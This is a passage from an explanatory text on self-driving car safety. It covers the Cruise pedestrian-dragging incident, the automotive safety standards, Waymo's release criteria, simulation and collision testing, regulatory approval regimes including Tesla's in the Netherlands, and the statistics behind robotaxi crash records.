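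The pull-over rule could also apply after other kinds of collision, so the rarity of this one, in which one car threw a pedestrian in front of another, was a poor guide to the size of the risk. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* later covered 950 driverless systems and estimated that all of them had the defect. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise filed the recall on 7 November. The recall concerned only the cars' behaviour after a collision. NHTSA was separately investigating whether they were cautious enough around pedestrians before one.

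By then California had suspended Cruise's permits, accusing it of failing to disclose the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company first met regulators, but nobody pointed it out to them. Cruise relied on a video to show it, and poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing the whole video.

Cruise employees had reason to find the sequence of events far-fetched, and some called it "unrealistic" or an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. It would be unfair to expect analysts to predict the Nissan, the tumble and the raised leg. But with STPA they could have started from the command to pull over and asked when it would be dangerous. One of the first cases to consider is a collision that leaves a person under the car, regardless of how the person got there.

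Exponent didn't review Cruise's wider safety processes, so its findings can't show whether anyone had raised this hazard. If anyone had, Cruise could have kept the car still until the system or a person had checked.

### When the fallback is the hazard

The garage door can simply stay up if the light beam fails, but a car in traffic has no position that is always safe. The usual goal is therefore a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't continue its trip. If a sensor fails, the best way to reach this condition is often to pull over to the side of the road, where other vehicles are less likely to hit the car.

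Cruise's design used the same remedy after some collisions. Stopping in the lane also causes problems, and San Francisco had already complained about stalled robotaxis that blocked traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design.

But pulling over reduces the risk only if nobody is in the way, and the software checked for this using the same tracking data that had just failed. A fallback that relies on the same perception as normal driving is likely to fail at the same time. Tempe had a similar weakness, because Uber relied on the operator as its fallback and assumed that she was watching. Each fallback would have worked in the situation its designers expected.

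Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why a privately owned automated car might have to stop, from flash ice to violent passengers. They stress that a minimal risk condition is the least risky state available, which isn't necessarily a safe one, and that existing rules give little detail on what should happen next. EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave this condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone.

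That rule might not have helped in San Francisco even if it had applied. When the robotaxi first stopped, it had not yet reached its minimal risk condition, which it was supposed to reach by pulling over. Koopman proposes a stricter rule, under which a car must not move after a collision until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone underneath the car. He also recommends a brief wait for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. Waiting on that street, which had a 25 mph limit, would have blocked a lane, whereas a car stopped on a motorway could cause a second crash, so the best fallback depends on the operational design domain.

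Remote staff can make mistakes too. Kröger and Brettin point out that these staff may be looking after several vehicles, may have incomplete data, and may need to act suddenly after a long quiet period. One of Cruise's remote operators later described seeing the woman on the robotaxi's bonnet and hearing the bumps, yet the remote team had classified the crash as a minor collision.

### How four standards divide the work

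The car industry now has separate standards for broken parts and for failures like these two.

| Standard | Edition | What it covers | Example from the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | None, though a dead radar would qualify |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards from functions that are inadequate without any malfunction, including foreseeable misuse | Uber's poor path prediction, and an operator watching television |
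| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Safety of AI in road vehicles, including its training data | Cruise's learned prediction of where the woman would go |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products | The claim that it is safer to pull over after a collision |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate what could happen if a function malfunctions, and a worse rating requires stricter development. The standard is still necessary, because even a car that predicts perfectly needs working brakes. But Uber's one-second delay worked as designed, so the standard would have done little about it.

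ISO 21448 addresses that kind of problem. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. Engineers have to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones through analysis and testing. For Uber, a pedestrian away from a crossing was a known scenario that the design didn't handle. Cruise's designers probably hadn't foreseen another car throwing a pedestrian into their car's path, but they should have foreseen a person being trapped under their car.

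ISO/PAS 8800 extends these ideas to AI components. For Cruise's prediction model, engineers might ask whether the training data included pedestrians who stop halfway across. Better data would not have fixed the ordinary design rules that engineers chose, such as discarding the tracking history, delaying the braking and pulling over after a side impact. Those rules were dangerous because they left too little room for errors in perception.

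UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, calls for a safety case that covers the whole product, including how the company operates it, but doesn't set a required crash rate. An assessor could have challenged Cruise's pull-over rule by asking for evidence that the car could detect a person underneath it.

At the time of the Tempe crash, the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 was available, but ISO 21448 and UL 4600 had not yet been published. Uber therefore had less guidance than companies have now, but it didn't need a new standard to appoint a safety manager or check the videos of its operators. Both newer standards were available to Cruise by October 2023.

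These standards also have less legal force in the United States than in Europe. European authorities must approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale, and Kröger and Brettin treat ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as mandatory for showing that a design meets the state of the art. US regulators rely on voluntary self-assessment. After Tempe, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated cars to submit safety assessments, and that NHTSA evaluate them. Arizona had no process for approving such tests, so Uber alone had decided that its car was ready for public roads.

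## Waymo's twelve criteria for approving a release

Waymo, like Uber before the Tempe crash, largely decides for itself when its cars are ready for US roads. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, list twelve criteria that the company applies to each release. A release is one version of the hardware and software, on one vehicle model, for one kind of service. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company also conducts a review before it expands to a new area or introduces a new vehicle model.

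### Absence of unreasonable risk

The criteria are meant to show that a release poses no unreasonable risk, which is how both US law and the car industry's standards define safety. ISO 26262 describes unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

Engineers can't test a car against that definition, so the standards add two practical terms. An acceptance criterion is a condition that represents the absence of unreasonable risk, and a validation target is a value used to show that the car meets that condition. For a robotaxi, the criterion might be that it injures people no more often than human drivers do on the same streets, and the target might be at most one injury per million miles. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain these terms in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Waymo's earlier account of its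 safety case.

The UN and EU regulations for automated cars are more specific. According to Nolte and colleagues, both treat risk as unreasonable when it is higher than that of a manual vehicle with a competent and careful driver. This gives engineers a benchmark, but they still have to work out how well such a driver would do.

### What Waymo measures

Three of the criteria cover engineering analysis. For system safety, analysts search for hazards and their causes, including malfunctions, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. They estimate each cause's probability and worst plausible severity and compare the result with a risk target. Any cause that exceeds the target needs a remedy. For cybersecurity, they rate each weakness by how hard it would be to attack and how bad the consequences could be. For verification and validation, each requirement has explicit tests. If the car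 hasn't passed them, staff assess the resulting risk.

Six more criteria predict how the car will behave on the road:

| Criterion | What Waymo measures | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Simulated collisions and serious injuries in emergencies that others cause | A model of a sober, attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, from real and simulated driving | A rate based on human drivers, adjusted for a fair comparison |
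| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve | Target rates that depend on the place and the size of the fleet |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and how often the car breaks important rules | Minimum scores and target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, taken from all the criteria | Targets that depend on the context, with a judgement by experts |
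| High-severity scenarios | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, how often new ones turn up, and how the car performs in them | Minimum coverage and driving requirements |

The impeded progress criterion balances the others. A car that stopped whenever its software was uncertain might have few collisions, but it would block traffic. Cruise's pull-over rule had the opposite fault, since it could move a car out of traffic when staying stopped was safer. Waymo therefore needs targets for both collisions and impeded progress.

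The remaining three criteria deal with problems that staff have already found or that appear in service. Under "conservative severity estimates", staff rate each software bug by its worst plausible outcome, so a defect like Cruise's would count as potentially fatal, however rare the crash that revealed it. Risk management considers likelihood as well as severity. If a risk is still above "very low" after remedies, it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline. The wording appears to allow a release while such issues are open, provided somebody has reviewed and approved each one. Finally, field safety staff monitor the cars in service and can suspend all or part of the service.

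Favarò and colleagues point out that several criteria, including system safety and field safety, assess whether staff have carried out a process properly. A good result on these doesn't show that the car drives well. The driving criteria apply to the whole car and don't depend on how its software works. They suit learned components because Waymo can retrain a network and repeat the same tests without explaining what changed inside it.

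### Collision avoidance testing

Waymo has described collision avoidance testing in enough detail for outsiders to follow it from start to finish. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain how the company used it before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover emergencies that someone else causes, such as a driver running a red light, but not broken sensors or conflicts that the Waymo car starts.

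The team first lists possible conflicts by systematically combining terms from a fixed vocabulary of road users, positions, manoeuvres, signals and road layouts. It removes combinations that can't lead to a conflict or that lie outside the operational design domain, then adds complications such as a steep hill, a low sun or a parked vehicle that blocks the view. The team checks its list against national crash databases to find missing types of crash. Police reports contain little detail about the seconds before a crash, so the team also uses recordings of ordinary drivers.

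For San Francisco, the team began with the scenarios from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix where Waymo already ran a driverless service. It dropped the roundabouts and added light rail crossings. Waymo's test cars had recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas as in Chandler, and crowds of more than 20 were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. The team therefore added scenarios such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaving a crosswalk and a person jumping from the back of a delivery truck.

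Engineers stage most scenarios on a closed track with drivers and mannequins, and record the car's sensor data. In simulation, they can then move the other road user closer or make it faster without risking a real collision. They generate artificial sensor data for scenes too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with trains. Waymo also applied STPA to the track sessions, and one result is that a second coordinator reviews each test plan.

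The benchmark is a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, which no human manages all the time. Its reaction time depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds:

reaction time = a + b × (time the event takes to unfold)

Waymo's researchers estimated a and b from recordings of drivers who had their eyes on the road. Suppose a is 0.5 seconds and b is 0.8. If a child darts out within half a second, the model reacts after 0.9 seconds. If a car drifts across the lane over two seconds, it reacts after 2.1 seconds. A lower a makes the benchmark stricter, and Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. At 30 mph, reacting 0.2 seconds earlier shortens the stopping distance by about 2.7 metres.

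Waymo then simulates the model driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best outcome, whereas a human would have to choose without knowing the outcome. In an earlier Waymo study of reconstructed fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The model is therefore a demanding benchmark, though it still depends on simplifying assumptions and some expert judgement.

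The team runs the new software and the model driver through every scenario and counts the collisions and "serious injury events". A collision between vehicles counts as a serious injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for a child on foot and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The software must do at least as well as the model driver on both measures in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, across all the vehicle scenarios together, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists.

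For San Francisco and Phoenix, the software met the criterion across a set of more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which included a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues don't report how many collisions the software or the model had, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed easily or narrowly.

### What the scenarios leave out

To check the scenarios against real driving, the team reviewed 419 simulated collisions. Each simulation started from a real situation where a test driver had taken over, and continued as if the driver had not. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of the collisions (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways.

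Kusano and colleagues stress that the scenarios covered most of the events, and they added new scenarios for the rest. But a method that produced more than 13,000 scenarios still missed a quarter of the emergencies in this sample. They also write that the collection "converges to a representative set", but one sample can't establish that. Waymo would need to report successive samples with a falling share of events that the scenarios don't cover. The high-severity criterion includes a similar measure, the rate at which new dangerous scenarios turn up, but Favarò and colleagues publish no figures for it.

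Waymo defines the 35 groups by the type of conflict and who is involved, so a weakness like SMIRK's with construction workers could also go unnoticed in the average for pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues say that testing every possible appearance could require hundreds or thousands of times as many scenarios. Waymo instead tests separately whether its perception software detects different kinds of road user.

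The collision count also leaves out collisions that affect only the rear of the Waymo car, although the count of serious injury events includes them. Neither count includes an estimate of whether the car's emergency manoeuvre would cause a road user outside the original conflict to crash. A release could therefore pass by braking so hard for a pedestrian that a lorry behind the car can't stop in time. Waymo has to rely on other criteria, such as predicted collision risk, to catch this.

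Waymo keeps the scenarios fixed so that it can compare one release with the next, and developers can also use them to test changes before a release candidate exists. This helps them find mistakes early, but it weakens the final test. If engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes scenarios they have already seen, the score will partly reflect tuning to those scenarios. Waymo reduces this problem by adding scenarios and by running new software on large amounts of recorded driving. A set of scenarios that developers never see would be a better check.

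A worse score doesn't always mean that a release drives worse. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the one before. Analysts found that it braked early and hard, whereas the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new release still met the criterion, and Waymo made no further changes. This seems reasonable, since a rule that rejected every drop in the score might have kept the riskier behaviour. But the decision depended on the company's interpretation of its own test, and outsiders can't check that interpretation without the recordings.

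### Whether the simulation is realistic

All of this evidence depends on the simulated car behaving like the real one. Before each start of driverless service, Waymo runs the same software through about 70 of the scenarios on a track, using soft mannequins. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most of the scenarios, the simulated car must also never fall behind the real one, which means it slows down no sooner.

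Both conditions are meant to keep the simulation conservative, but they are fairly loose. As Kusano and colleagues describe it, the first compares total collisions, so an extra simulated collision in one scenario can offset a missed one in another. The second would still hold if the simulation were too optimistic in 34 of the 70 scenarios. The track tests also use only soft targets that the car can safely hit, mainly representing pedestrians and cyclists, whereas 52% of the full set involves vehicles.

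Kusano and colleagues also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software. Across these runs, the collision scores usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group, and the scores for serious injury events by no more than 0.6%. This shows that the simulation is repeatable, which is necessary but doesn't make it accurate.

In November 2026, ISO published the first international standard for checking such simulations, ISO/PAS 34506, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. It covers how well a simulation performs, how its makers developed it and how people use it. Use matters because a simulation that is accurate for pedestrians in daylight may be useless for lorries in fog. The standard gives companies and regulators a common method, but it doesn't replace regulatory requirements, and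 someone still has to show that a particular simulation is good enough for a particular claim.

### How the committees decide

Each criterion has an owner, a specialist who oversees the tests, recommends targets and writes a report on each release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision. It also approves the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each evaluation begins. Fixing them in advance makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

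The results sometimes conflict. For example, a new release might have fewer predicted collisions than the old one but get stranded more often near motorways. No criterion automatically overrides the others, and a single failed measure seldom decides whether a release is approved. But Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked whole releases and led to restrictions on cars already in service.

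The Safety Board can also approve a release with conditions. In this example, it could keep the cars off motorways. It could also introduce the release gradually, limit total miles, or allow more miles in a city where the company has better evidence. New criteria usually start as extra information and become part of the formal review once staff trust them.

These conditions have different effects on risk. Suppose Waymo expects one serious injury per five million miles from a release that has trouble in fog. If it limits the fleet to 500,000 miles, it can expect 0.1 serious injuries. But the limit doesn't reduce the risk to a pedestrian who meets one of the cars in fog. Keeping the cars off the road in fog would protect that pedestrian, as long as Waymo can reliably predict fog.

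Unlike Waymo's criteria, Browne and Bailey's gates for military systems each set a minimum standard that a system must meet. Waymo's approach makes sense when the measures are imprecise, since twelve strict gates could stop a good release because of one noisy result. Its weakness is that a committee under commercial pressure can find a strong result to offset a weak one. A compromise would be to set strict minimums for a few criteria, such as injuries to vulnerable road users, and use judgement for the rest.

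### A company that sets its own targets

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators have to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum values, and they refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its targets. Waymo says it published the criteria because companies have no agreed way to show that a car is ready, and it hopes to influence future standards and regulations.

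The industry should agree on measures before setting common limits, but Waymo could publish its own targets now. Without them, outsiders can check whether the company has considered an issue but not how strict its targets are. Two companies could adopt all twelve criteria and accept injury rates that differ tenfold. Favarò and colleagues also warn that the criteria aren't sufficient and depend on good safety management, which is even harder to judge from outside.

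Other criticism concerns the idea of safety behind the criteria. Nolte and colleagues report that Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen object to defining safety only by net harm. For example, a fleet could injure fewer people overall than human drivers do but injure more cyclists. Nolte and colleagues partly disagree, because existing definitions of risk already leave room for other kinds of harm. Waymo answers that it uses both overall rates and the car's behaviour in individual events, and doesn't have to choose between them. Its separate criterion for vulnerable road users supports this. But no criterion overrides the others, so readers can't tell what the Safety Board would do if cyclists fared worse and everyone else fared better.

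Leveson has warned that people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour. At Waymo, one team writes the safety case, others run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. These precautions are sensible, but everyone involved works for the company. Waymo's crash record can later be used to check its predictions. The school bus recall of 2025 showed that an approved release can still have a safety defect.

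### Who decides elsewhere

Countries differ in whether an outside authority has to agree before the cars go into service.

| Rules | Who decides | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, and the regulator can act on defects later | No unreasonable risk | Existing system |
| EU rules | A national authority approves the vehicle type | No more risk than with a competent, careful driver | In force |
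| UN Regulation 185 | An approval authority | No unreasonable risk | Adopted in June 2026, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The government authorises the vehicle | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Act passed in 2024, safety principles published as a draft |

Under the US system, companies can start sooner, but regulators may discover a problem only after a crash, as they did with Cruise. States can add their own conditions, such as California's permits. In 2021 Waymo proposed that, as a first step towards regulation, manufacturers should certify their own detailed safety cases. They would have to set out their reasoning, but they would still make the decision themselves.

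Under type approval, the manufacturer has to convince an authority before selling a vehicle. Nolte and colleagues note that legislators must therefore write rules before the technology can enter the market, and that authorities need enough expertise to judge it. The UN regulation is the first set of global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. It will require manufacturers to provide rigorous testing, audits of how they manage safety, continuous monitoring and data recording, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Much of this resembles Waymo's own process, except that somebody outside the company checks it.

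Britain is still settling the details. The government published a draft Statement of Safety Principles in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* says the draft has ten principles, which aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), says this standard is higher than that of the average driver. Average crash rates include people who were drunk or looking at their phones, so NIEON is closer to the British standard than a benchmark based on ordinary crash records would be.

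The draft has the same weakness as Waymo's criteria. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK supports the principles but asks for clear definitions, objective measures and practical requirements for evidence. An authority deciding whether a car protects vulnerable road users will need some idea of how much protection is enough.

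### Tesla's European approval

A dispute over Tesla shows that outside approval doesn't necessarily make the evidence public. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. Despite its name, this is a driver assistance system, so it falls under different rules from a Waymo robotaxi. RDW stresses that the driver remains responsible and must stay in control.

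RDW tested FSD Supervised for more than 18 months on its track and on public roads. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* concludes that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. This is a weaker claim than saying the system is as safe as a careful driver without assistance. It also depends on the driver's attention, the safeguard that failed in Tempe, although Tesla's monitoring is continuous.

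The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects that no public evidence supports RDW's statement that correct use of the system improves road safety. In a letter to ministers in June 2026, ETSC added that US federal authorities had two open investigations into the American version, one of them into cars running red lights. ETSC also objected, in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), that a committee that meets in private could extend one country's approval to the whole EU.

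An open investigation doesn't prove a defect, and RDW may have good evidence that it hasn't published, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. They know more about how Waymo tests its cars than about what RDW found when it tested Tesla's, even though RDW is the independent body.

Tesla has changed its system amid public criticism and questions from regulators. Officials in the Nordic countries had doubts about its name, its handling of speed limits and its performance on icy roads. Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving. In November, RDW approved a reduction in how far the system can exceed the speed limit (Afonso 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Its maximum speed on a 50 km/h road falls from 75 to 55 km/h.

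The EU had not approved Tesla's driver-assistance system by early December 2026. Its committee of member states did not vote at two earlier meetings, according to The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), and next meets on 15 December. Germany's transport minister supports fast approval, Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*. But Jakobi writes in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before EU-wide approval.

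## How many miles it takes to show that a robotaxi is safe

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind an approval, but they can count crashes once the cars are on the road. US companies have to report their automated cars' crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. How much these numbers can prove depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile on average. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, the fleet must drive far enough without a death for this chance to fall to 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

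n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths without a death. Here, 95% confidence means that a fleet with a death rate of r would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, not that this fleet has a 95% probability of being safe.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the formula to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

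Other claims need even more driving:

| What the company wants to show | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileage in the second row is high because the random error in a count is roughly its square root, and it takes about 96 deaths to bring the error down to 20%. The last row gives the distance at which a fleet that really is 20% better would have an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries need far fewer miles because they are about 70 times as common as deaths.

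Carmakers already use this reasoning for simpler systems. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from ISO 21448, in which an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 100 billion kilometres a year and have 200,000 such collisions, they average one every 500,000 kilometres. The test cars must then drive about 1.5 million kilometres without braking falsely, which is feasible for a carmaker. For fully self-driving cars, the same method requires distances that Betschinske and colleagues consider infeasible.

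Aircraft engineers face a much harder version of the problem, because they aim for critical systems that fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can show such reliability by testing. By the formula above, one computer would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would need about 34 years.

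Running two separately written programs and testing each to a modest standard is enough only if their failures are independent. If each program fails once in about 30,000 hours, independent failures would occur in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli pointed out that no feasible test can confirm independence at such low rates. The same doubt would apply to two garage-door networks trained on the same photographs.

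Road deaths are common by comparison. At 25 mph, the American death rate works out to about one per 3.7 million hours of driving, so a large robotaxi fleet can eventually test claims that an aircraft maker can't.

### Waymo's record on injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. Waymo compares the fleet's crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which a Waymo car touched another road user or object, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked in a valid space. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved.

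Readers can calculate approximate crash counts from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. For example, Waymo reports 94.82% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer. Human drivers would therefore have had 55 ÷ 0.9482 ≈ 58 such crashes, and Waymo had about 3.

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
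|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human figures as exact. Even so, chance can't explain differences this large. The last two rows also show large reductions for pedestrians and cyclists, so the lower total doesn't conceal higher rates for them.

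The count of three could still rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious injuries and marks a case as "unknown" until it has the report. In June 2026 a speeding SUV ran into the back of a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. It isn't clear from Waymo's headline totals whether this crash is one of the three. Even a true count of ten would be 83% below the human figure.

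### What the record can't yet show about deaths

Waymo includes deaths in its total for serious injuries and doesn't report them separately. Its guide to the data files (Waymo, 2025) lists no column for deaths either, so a researcher has to look up each crash in NHTSA's records. The number of fatal crashes in the comparison is therefore between zero and three, not counting any that still lack a police report.

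Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is the wrong benchmark for this count. It covers all roads, including freeways, whereas Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on other streets. It also counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts how many of its cars were in crashes. A fatal collision between two cars is one crash, but it goes on the record of both cars.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, has published figures that match Waymo's driving more closely. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in the four urban areas where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. At that rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

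| Waymo's fatal crashes | 95% interval, per 100 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.4 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.01 to 2.1 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.1 to 2.7 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.2 to 3.2 | 15% |

If Waymo has had zero or one fatal crash, compared with the benchmark's six, chance would not easily explain the difference, but it could explain two or three. The benchmark is rough, though, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes kill fewer people. If human drivers would have had three fatal crashes on Waymo's streets instead of six, even a perfect record would be borderline evidence. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

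Showing that a robotaxi is safer than human drivers may not take billions of miles, because Kalra and Paddock's largest figures assume a small improvement. If Waymo's cars are in 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, and the benchmark of 2.2 is right, about 290 million miles would have a good chance of showing that they are safer.

With so few events, a single freak accident can change the result. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The crash came after the period Waymo's data cover, and Dallas isn't one of the five areas in the comparison. If it had happened in one of those areas during that period, it would probably have counted as a fatal crash, even though another driver started it.

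### Whether the comparison is fair

The human figures depend on two large adjustments. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by nearly half. It makes no correction for underreporting in the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Waymo also gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These tend to be dense areas with more crashes, and this weighting raised the human rates by 18% to 29% in data up to July 2024.

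Both adjustments are reasonable, but they come from the company whose cars are being tested, and the national estimate of unreported crashes may not be right for these cities. Without either adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to roughly 540, and Waymo's 183 is still about 66% lower.

The IIHS figures provide a stricter benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 in Waymo's benchmark, because they included whole urban areas and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury rate is about 55% lower than their figure. This comparison is biased against Waymo, whose count includes minor injuries that most drivers would never report. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate under both benchmarks, but the size of the difference depends a lot on which one is used.

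In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published results in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* for the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. Compared with human drivers, they found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Peer reviewers checked the method, which Waymo's own researchers had chosen.

Teoh and colleagues did the comparison independently. They read the descriptions of 977 separate incidents involving automated cars in NHTSA's files. For each real crash on a public road, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had been an ordinary one. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted doubtful cases as reportable. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with an interval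 from 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and there were no deaths.

The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there. The study also relies on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions, and some of the descriptions are vague or partly redacted.

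Empty cars explain some of the difference in injuries. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least one person who could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars.

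Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. Waymo describes a study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo took part in this study too.

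These results don't cover freeways, which Waymo is leaving out of the comparison until it has more miles there. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many of them involved serious mistakes by other drivers, and Waymo's own mistakes were almost always excessive caution. One of its cars had stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Excessive caution that may only hold up traffic on a city street can cause a high-speed crash on a freeway.

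The benchmark is the average driver, so it also doesn't show whether Waymo meets the British and European standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

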